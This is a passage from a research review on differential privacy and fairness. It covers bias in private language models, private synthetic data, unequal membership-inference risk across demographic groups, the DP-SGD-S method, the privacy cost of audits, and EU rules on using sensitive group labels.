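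Tenorio and colleagues suggest that clipping and noise weaken the stereotypes a model picks up from frequent word combinations. However, VaultGemma is also a much weaker model. It answered 11.2% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3. The more capable of the two non-private models also had the higher stereotype score on every test, so scores may rise with ability whether or not training is private. Sinha and colleagues compare VaultGemma's abilities to those of GPT-2, a non-private model from about five years earlier. Tenorio and colleagues did not include GPT-2 in their bias tests, though doing so would have helped to separate the effect of privacy from that of ability.

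The WinoBias results also suggest that VaultGemma's low scores partly reflect weak language skills. Identifying whom the pronoun refers to requires understanding the meaning of type 1 sentences, such as "The engineer called the nurse because she had a fever", while grammar is enough for type 2 sentences, such as "The engineer called the nurse and thanked her". VaultGemma favoured stereotypical pronouns in type 2 sentences as often as the other models did, so it had learned to link occupations with gender. It may have been neutral on type 1 sentences because it could not work out whom the pronoun referred to.

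The advantage was less consistent when the models wrote text. Tenorio and colleagues had them complete prompts from two collections about men, women, Black people and white people, then rated the completions automatically. VaultGemma had the smallest gap between groups in three of four comparisons of regard (how favourably a text portrays someone), but in none of four comparisons of sentiment. On one collection, 3.0% of its completions about Black people and 2.2% of those about white people were toxic, compared with 5.3% and 3.2% for Gemma 3.

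The remaining tests provide almost no evidence about bias in VaultGemma. On BBQ, it answered 31% to 36% of the answerable questions correctly, about the rate expected from guessing among three options. Its stereotype scores were close to 50, as expected from random answers. The researchers also asked the models to predict income, re-arrest and credit risk from written descriptions of people. With eight worked examples in the credit prompt, VaultGemma had an accuracy of zero and a gap of zero on every fairness measure, probably because it gave no usable answers.

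### Private fine-tuning and gender bias

Private fine-tuning appeared to increase bias in an earlier study. In *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning*, Srivastava, Mardziel and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned DistilGPT2, a non-private model with 82 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. They gave it 468 pairs of prompts that differed only in gender, such as "The woman should work as a" and "The man should work as a". An automatic classifier scored the toxicity of the completions from 0 to 1. The last column gives the stereotype score on StereoSet items about race and religion.

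| Model | Toxicity, male prompts | Toxicity, female prompts | Gap | Stereotype score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.074 | 0.092 | 0.018 | 60.2 |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 0.019 | 0.035 | 0.016 | 57.3 |
| Fine-tuned, ε = 3 | 0.068 | 0.120 | 0.052 | 60.1 |
| Fine-tuned, ε = 10 | 0.052 | 0.131 | 0.079 | 58.4 |
| Fine-tuned, ε = 20 | 0.081 | 0.167 | 0.087 | 58.2 |

All the private models had a wider toxicity gap than the non-private one, and the researchers also found more gender bias on their five other measures. But the private models were more toxic overall. At ε = 3, completions about women were 1.8 times as toxic as those about men, about the same ratio as without privacy. The toxicity gap grew as privacy became weaker, which is hard to explain if privacy caused it. Srivastava and colleagues report that bias generally fell as ε rose, with occasional spikes they attribute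 to randomness in training.

The stereotype scores do not show that private training added any bias. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score from 60.2 to 57.3, while private fine-tuning at ε = 3 barely changed it. The private model may have learned less from Wikipedia and so kept more of its original bias. Learning less could also explain VaultGemma's low scores, because VaultGemma started with no stereotypes and could only learn them during private training. It would not explain the toxicity gap, which grew well beyond that of the original model.

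Srivastava and colleagues attribute the increase to clipping. Text with many female words had longer gradients than text with many male words, and private training widened the difference, so clipping removed more of what the model could learn from text about women. Another experiment, in which they swapped the gendered words, complicates this explanation. The model was slightly worse at predicting male words in passages originally about women, even though those passages had the shorter gradients.

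### Counterfactual data augmentation

To reduce the bias, Srivastava and colleagues used counterfactual data augmentation, which adds a copy of the training text with the genders swapped. If the text contains "He works as a doctor", the model also trains on "She works as a doctor", so each occupation appears equally often with male and female words. The researchers used a list of 248 gendered words and swapped them in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the training text.

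Private training increased bias less when more of the text was swapped. The correlation between the amount of swapping and the increase in bias was −0.97 for the balance of male and female words in the model's output and −0.71 for toxicity, but only −0.28 for sentiment. Each correlation is based on only five levels of swapping. In a separate run at ε = 50, the toxicity gap was 0.027 without privacy, 0.098 with privacy, and 0.065 with privacy and augmentation, so augmentation removed about half of the increase.

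The method suits gender because English marks it with pairs of words such as "he" and "she". Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that it is harder to apply to groups that single words do not identify. Augmentation can also weaken privacy because each original sentence appears in two versions. If the privacy calculation treats these as separate records, the guarantee for the original weakens to roughly 2ε. A developer could avoid this by clipping the combined gradient of each pair, but the researchers do not mention this adjustment.

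### Rare facts

Private language models may also know less about small groups. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) found that a private model learned a fact only if it appeared several times in the training data. At stricter privacy levels, the model did not learn the fact even at the highest frequencies tested.

They also fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles that included 124 about AI products and topics, most of them too recent to be in its original training data. When the model wrote articles on those topics, 37.7% of its claims were correct after fine-tuning without differential privacy, compared with 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The original model, which was not trained on the articles, scored 32.9%. The private models often made false statements instead of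 leaving out the facts they had not learned.

These experiments did not compare demographic groups, but they fit Feldman's argument about rare examples. They suggest that a private model could make more false statements about a minority's history or medical needs if few documents cover these topics.

### Private synthetic data

An organisation can also use differential privacy to produce a synthetic dataset, made up of artificial records that resemble the real ones. Anyone can then analyse the synthetic records or train a model on them without any further loss of privacy. Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2021), in *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, tested whether this preserves the sizes of groups and the accuracy of classifiers for each of them. They compared three generators:

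- **PrivBayes** counts how often small sets of attributes occur together, adds noise to the counts, and draws new records from the result.
- **DP-WGAN** trains one neural network to produce records and another to tell them from real ones, using DP-SGD for the second.
- **PATE-GAN** uses PATE instead of DP-SGD to train the second network.

They used ε from 0.01 to 100 and, for each setting, trained ten generators and drew ten datasets from each.

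PrivBayes made group sizes more equal, and the effect grew as ε fell. The researchers call this a Robin Hood effect and attribute it to PrivBayes replacing negative noisy counts with zero. Suppose a table has 50 cells for a minority, with 2 people in each, and 50 for a majority, with 198 in each. With Laplace noise of scale 10, many of the minority's counts fall below zero, and PrivBayes raises them to zero. The average minority cell then rises from 2 to about 6.1, while the majority's cells hardly change. The minority's share of the data grows from 1% to about 3%, but the extra people come from the noise.

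PATE-GAN usually did the opposite, which the researchers call a Matthew effect. When women made up less than 10% of the Adult data, it produced hardly any records of women except at ε = 0.01. On MNIST with a tenth of the usual number of 8s, it produced no 8s, even without privacy noise. DP-WGAN mostly preserved the proportions of men and women above ε = 0.1, but did less well with many small groups.

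Classifiers did not simply inherit these shifts. Minorities generally lost more accuracy, or had more variable results, whichever way the generator had changed their numbers. Classifiers trained on PrivBayes data behaved most like private classifiers trained directly on the real data. For those private classifiers, women in the Adult data lost more accuracy than men at or below the following values of ε:

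| Women's share of the data | ε |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 |
| 10% or 25% | 1 |
| 5% | 10 |
| 1% | 100 |

At ε ≤ 0.1, PATE-GAN's synthetic data also linked sex to income and length of hospital stay, although Ganev and colleagues had balanced the real data so that sex was unrelated to either. A model trained on such synthetic data could learn to discriminate by sex.

### Later work on synthetic data

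Researchers now often use MST and AIM, two generators that, like PrivBayes, add noise to counts. *Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) reviews earlier tests and reports that such generators tend to preserve accuracy for subgroups better than neural networks do.

Synthetic data can serve groups unequally even without privacy noise. In *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) point out that a generator may be too simple to represent one group's patterns. For instance, MST links attributes in a tree, so it cannot capture an outcome that depends on two other attributes jointly. If that pattern occurs in only one group, the synthetic data will misrepresent that group.

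Andrey and colleagues propose training a separate generator for each group. Each person's record goes to only one generator, so training several does not increase ε, although they use a small part of the privacy budget (1% in their experiments) for noisy counts of the group sizes. But a small group can no longer benefit from patterns it shares with others. In a dataset of 10,000 people, the generator for a minority of 100 would have to learn everything from those 100 records, despite the noise. The researchers therefore expect the method to help when groups have different patterns, but not when the main problem is a shortage of data.

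Angelozzi and Arcolezi tested whether standard fairness methods still work on private synthetic data. They used AIM to generate synthetic versions of four datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, and applied the methods before, during or after training a classifier. Adjusting the trained classifier's predictions gave the most reliable balance between fairness and accuracy. Reweighting the synthetic records also improved fairness consistently but often lowered accuracy. Changing the training procedure preserved accuracy but improved fairness less.

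## Unequal privacy protection and the need for group labels

A private model can be equally accurate for every group and still leak more about some groups than others. Most methods for closing accuracy gaps require data on which group each person belongs to, which is often sensitive.

### One limit, different risks

The privacy budget sets the same worst-case limit for everyone in the training data, but people's actual risk below that limit can differ. Researchers often measure risk by the attacker's advantage, which is the share of members that a membership inference attack correctly flags minus the share of non-members it wrongly flags. Pure differential privacy at ε = 1 limits the advantage to 46 percentage points. The advantage could be 2 points for one group and 20 for another without violating the guarantee. At ε = 10 the limit is 99.99 points, so the guarantee alone permits almost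 any difference between groups.

Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) proved in *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks* that a limit of this kind applies to each group and to the difference between any two groups. They also cite work showing that the limit holds only if the training records are independent of one another. If all the training records came from one hospital, for example, an attacker might recognise them by the hospital without learning anything from the model.

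### How researchers measure risk by group

The usual membership inference test uses the model's loss, which tends to be lower on records from the training data (members) than on other records (non-members). The tester takes equal numbers of each and flags every record with a loss below some threshold. If this catches 60% of members and wrongly flags 50% of non-members, the attack's advantage is the difference, 10 percentage points. To compare groups, the tester repeats the attack within each one, usually with a separate threshold because a model's typical loss varies between groups.

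An attack can succeed even when members and non-members of the training set have the same average loss. Suppose that, within a group, a model has a loss of 0.5 on every member, 0 on half of the non-members, and 1 on the other half. Both averages are 0.5, but an attacker can identify every member by looking for losses of exactly 0.5. Kulynych and colleagues showed that the best attacker's advantage on a group depends on how much the whole distribution of the model's outputs differs between the group's members and non-members.

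The risk to small groups is easy to overestimate. Kulynych and colleagues tested several attacks on a model that ignored its training data, so the true advantage of any attack was zero for every group. One common attack, which uses whichever threshold best separates the actual members from the non-members, showed an advantage of about 4 points for a group of 50 records. With so few records, some threshold will separate the two slightly by luck. The error grew as groups shrank, so this attack can make small groups look more exposed even when they are not. An earlier version of the researchers' paper used a method with a similar bias. Two other attacks passed the test, including one that uses each group's average training loss as the threshold.

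### Evidence that risk is unequal

A group can face a higher privacy risk when it has fewer examples in the training data. In *Effects of Differential Privacy and Data Skewness on Membership Inference Vulnerability* (2019), cars were less vulnerable than the average CIFAR-10 class when all classes were equally common, but they became increasingly vulnerable as the researchers removed car images from the training data.

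Kulynych and colleagues found the same pattern in artificial data. They compared a group of 2,500 records with a second group of 100 to 2,500 records, whose data were also harder to classify. Neural networks leaked slightly more about the second group even when the two groups were the same size, so group size was not the only cause.

They then trained 200 models of each type on Adult and on 50,000 Texas hospital records, and compared privacy risk across racial groups. On Adult, a network with eight hidden neurons gave the attacker an average advantage of 0.4 points, yet the risk differed significantly between groups. On the hospital data, a network with 32 hidden neurons gave an average advantage of 6.6 points, and the risk differed between almost every pair of groups.

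On these two datasets, neither ordinary logistic regression nor private logistic regression at ε = 1, 2 or 10 showed significant differences in leakage between groups, so the results can't show whether privacy removes such differences. The artificial data are better evidence because ordinary logistic regression leaked significantly more about a group of 100 records, and with private training the difference was no longer significant. Privacy reduced accuracy considerably, from 78.3% to 71.1% on the hospital data at ε = 10.

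Other attacks also succeed more often for some groups than others. In *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (2022), an attack that infers missing facts about people from a model's predictions was right about marital status for 85.9% of women and 62.4% of men. Part of this difference may not come from the model, since guessing the more common status for each sex would probably also be more accurate for one sex than the other.

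### When fairness constraints raise the risk

Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, found that requiring a model to treat groups equally can raise the privacy risk for the subgroup it had served worst. They trained neural networks on artificial data, with and without requiring equalized odds. The smallest of four subgroups made up about 2% of the 2,500 records. The table shows the results for that subgroup in per cent. An attacker guessing at random would be right 50% of the time.

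| | Ordinary model | Fair model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training records | 47.8 | 81.2 |
| Accuracy on new records | 41.6 | 53.8 |
| Attacker's accuracy | 60.7 | 68.3 |

The attacker's accuracy on the other subgroups rose by at most 1.3 points. The fair model had partly memorised the small subgroup instead of learning a general pattern. The fairness constraint reduced the equalized odds gap from 37 points to 0.1 on the training data, but only from 43 points to 28 on new data. Chang and Shokri used the attack that overestimates the risk to small groups, but Kulynych and colleagues expect this error to cancel out because the comparison is between two models on the same subgroup.

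Decision trees trained on real data gave similar results. On law school records, with race as the protected attribute, the fairness constraint raised the attacker's accuracy on the worst-served subgroup from 71.1% to 81.8%. The model's accuracy on new members of that subgroup rose only from 10.8% to 11.8%. Chang and Shokri chose this subgroup by the model's accuracy, not by social disadvantage, and it consisted of white students with the rarer outcome.

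The fairness algorithm may also have raised the risk by combining several classifiers, which can fit the training data more closely than one. On COMPAS, training accuracy rose from 72.4% to 79.4% under a loose constraint, even though the racial gap in the training data did not narrow. The constraint itself also mattered, because tightening it on the law school data raised the attacker's accuracy from 77.7% to 81.8%.

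Fairness methods do not always increase leakage. When Chang and Shokri adjusted the decisions of a finished model instead, the attacker's accuracy on the small artificial subgroup fell from 63.9% to 55.0%. But this achieved equalized odds mainly by reducing training accuracy for a better-served subgroup from 85.6% to 48.4%. A later audit, *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026), found that minority subgroups leaked more in all its datasets, but the effect of fairness methods varied. One method lowered the risk for some subgroups, although it was probably the same algorithm that raised the risk in Chang and Shokri's experiments.

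The attacker's average accuracy can also hide serious leaks. If an attacker could identify 2% of members with certainty and had to guess about everyone else, they would be right only 50.5% of the time. *Exposing Hidden Vulnerabilities* (Purkait, Brighton and Keuleers, 2025) therefore argues that studies of fair models should measure how many members an attacker can identify with very few false alarms.

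Chang and Shokri did not train their models with differential privacy. Under a DP guarantee, a fairness constraint could still raise a group's risk, but not above the limit set by ε and δ.

### DP-SGD-S

*On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* proposes DP-SGD-S, a version of DP-SGD that aims to make privacy risk more equal across groups. This work first required a practical way to measure the risk to each record. The most direct way is to train many models with the record and many without it, but at 400 models per record, testing 600 records would require 240,000 models.

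Their shortcut tests all the records at once. For each pair of models, they randomly split the records in two and train one model on each half. After they train 400 models, each record has been in the training data for 200 of them and left out for the other 200. For each record, they find the loss threshold that best separates these two groups of models and calculate the attacker's advantage. They then average the advantage within each group of records. The gap in risk is the highest group average minus the lowest. On 600 images of digits, the shortcut agreed closely with the direct method on average.

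Choosing the best threshold again overestimates the risk. With 200 results of each kind, a record with no risk would show an advantage of about 6 points on average. But every record goes through the same number of trials, so this error does not especially affect small groups.

Groups with larger gradients tended to have higher privacy risk, so DP-SGD-S clips those groups' gradients more.

1. Clip every gradient in the batch to length 1.
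2. For each group, average these clipped gradients with added noise and measure the length of the result. Do the same for the whole batch.
3. Set the group's threshold to C · min(τ, batch length / group length), where C is the base threshold and τ is an upper limit, usually 2.
4. Clip the original gradients to their group's threshold, add them up, add noise in proportion to the highest threshold, and update the model.

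A group whose average gradient is twice as long as the batch's gets half the base clipping threshold. DPSGD-F does the opposite, giving groups with long gradients a higher threshold to protect their accuracy. Raising the threshold for a small, difficult group may therefore let the model learn more from the group's records but also leak more about them.

The table compares DP-SGD-S with ordinary DP-SGD. The groups are the ten digits in MNIST (1,000 images of each), men and women in Adult, and racial or ethnic groups in the other two datasets. Accuracy is in per cent and the gap in risk is in percentage points.

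| Dataset | Accuracy, DP-SGD, ε = 10 | Accuracy, DP-SGD-S, ε = 10 | Accuracy, DP-SGD, ε = 1 | Gap in risk, no privacy | Gap in risk, DP-SGD, ε = 10 | Gap in risk, DP-SGD-S, ε = 10 | Gap in risk, DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.5 | 92.6 | 89.1 | 4.92 | 3.54 | 2.92 | 1.83 |
| Adult | 84.9 | 84.9 | 84.8 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Law school | 89.7 | 89.6 | 89.6 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
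| UTKFace | 86.8 | 84.6 | 81.6 | 1.75 | 1.19 | 0.74 | 0.24 |

At ε = 10, DP-SGD-S narrowed the gap in risk on all four datasets, losing about 2 points of accuracy on the image datasets and almost none on the others. But ordinary DP-SGD with a smaller ε could probably have done about as well, and a smaller ε would also give everyone a stronger privacy guarantee. On MNIST, interpolating linearly between DP-SGD's results at ε = 10 and ε = 1 gives a gap of about 2.9 points at the accuracy of DP-SGD-S, the same as the actual gap for DP-SGD-S. On UTKFace, the interpolated gap is 0.78 points, compared with 0.74 for DP-SGD-S.

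The noise in step 2 may explain why the method did no better on images. It is about ten times as strong as the noise in step 4, so that step 2 adds little to the total privacy loss. The MNIST network has about 25,000 parameters, so if the noise multiplier in step 4 is 0.5, the noise vector in step 2 has a length of about 800. The sum of the 256 clipped gradients in a batch has a length of at most 256. The thresholds would then depend mostly on noise and group size, and ten equally common digits would get similar thresholds.

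In 15 of 16 experimental settings, DP-SGD-S did not raise any group's risk compared with DP-SGD, so it did not equalise risk by increasing the risk to better-protected groups. One group's risk rose in the remaining setting, UTKFace at ε = 1. Outcomes also remained unequal, as on the law school data, where the accuracy gap between racial groups was 15.0 points without differential privacy and 15.6 with DP-SGD-S at ε = 10.

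### Public, protected and absent group labels

DP-SGD-S, DPSGD-F, ASC and most other methods that train directly for fairness need a group label for every training record. How well the labels are protected depends on the privacy guarantee.

Some guarantees, like ASC's, treat the group labels as public. The developer can then use exact group sizes, but the model may reveal who belongs to which group. This risk may be acceptable if the groups are regions of a country and people's addresses are already public, but it is much harder to justify if the groups are based on ethnicity or a diagnosis.

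Other privacy guarantees protect the group labels. If the guarantee covers the whole record, the developer has to add noise to every statistic that uses group membership, and the noise distorts small groups most. A narrower guarantee, like those of Jagielski and colleagues and of Tran, Fioretto and Van Hentenryck, covers only the group label. Under this guarantee, an attacker might learn that someone was in a database of criminal defendants, even if their race stays private.

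The third option is to train without group labels, using a method such as DPSGD-Global-Adapt or bounded adaptive clipping. The developer then has no group labels to protect during training, but cannot check whether the method helped a particular group. As a compromise, the developer can ask a separate set of volunteers for their group and use their records only for testing. But the volunteers may not be typical of their groups, and they need privacy protection too.

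### The privacy cost of an audit

The guarantee for a trained model does not cover the people in a separate test set. If an auditor publishes exact accuracy figures for each group, someone who knows the results for everyone else in a group can work out whether the model was right about the last person. An auditor can prevent this by adding Laplace noise with scale 1/ε to the number of correct predictions in each group. For a group of known size n, the noise in the published accuracy then has a standard deviation of

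√2 / (nε).

The table compares this with the ordinary sampling error for a model that is 80% accurate, in percentage points.

| People in the group | Sampling error | Noise at ε = 0.1 | Noise at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 | 28.3 | 2.8 |
| 500 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| 5,000 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

At ε = 0.1, the audit is useless for a group of 50 but has little added error for a group of 5,000. Auditors therefore need the most privacy budget for the groups whose results are already the least reliable.

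If each person belongs to only one group, publishing the accuracy of every group uses a total of ε from the privacy budget, however many groups there are. Publishing separate results by race, sex and age uses 3ε, because each person appears in all three. Repeated audits of the same people also add to the total, and if the auditor tests the model on its training data, the ε of the audit adds to the ε of training. An unpublished audit also uses privacy budget if its results affect which model the developer releases, as tuning does.

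Auditing membership risk by group takes much more computing. The 400 models for one MNIST audit of DP-SGD-S took about five hours on a cluster with ten GPUs. Kulynych and colleagues warn that regulators may not have enough records from a minority to detect unequal risk. They also worry about "privacy-washing", in which a company uses a reassuring average to hide the risk to a small group.

### European rules on group labels

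In the European Union, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the processing of "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. These categories include data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. They also include genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so developers can compare men with women under the GDPR's ordinary rules, but they need an exception to compare ethnic groups or people with and without a disability.

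This obstacle remains even with differential privacy, because Article 9 already applies when the developer collects the labels and trains on them. Differential privacy limits only what the finished model reveals.

*Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) examines Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act. This provision allowed providers of high-risk AI systems, the companies that develop them or have them developed, to process special categories of data when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers had to restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they had corrected the bias.

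In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a broader rule, which would cover providers and deployers (organisations that use AI systems) for all AI systems and models, according to a document from the Council of the EU. The EU's data protection authorities responded in January 2026 that such processing should remain strictly necessary and clearly limited in scope, the National Law Review reports.

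The final law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It entered into force three days later, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), a page from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The law added Article 4a to the AI Act. The article keeps the "strictly necessary" test for providers of high-risk systems, according to the text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act*. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, reports that the law also extends the permission to deployers and other providers.

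The conditions in Article 4a apply in addition to those of the GDPR. The first is that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias effectively. A developer might argue that private synthetic data are not enough for small groups, because generators can distort a group's size and the patterns in its data. For training, the argument for using group labels is weaker if a method without them works nearly as well.

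The GDPR itself may also change. The EU has a separate proposal for a "data omnibus", and its member states agreed on their position in October 2026, according to *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page of the German news site netzpolitik.org. In November the site still described the GDPR changes as plans.

Article 4a also may not cover every accuracy gap that private training causes. For high-risk systems, its permission refers to the AI Act's rules on examining and correcting biases in datasets. A gap due to too few records from one group fits that description well. A gap that appears only because DP-SGD clips gradients and adds noise is harder to classify, since a non-private model trained on the same data might not have it.
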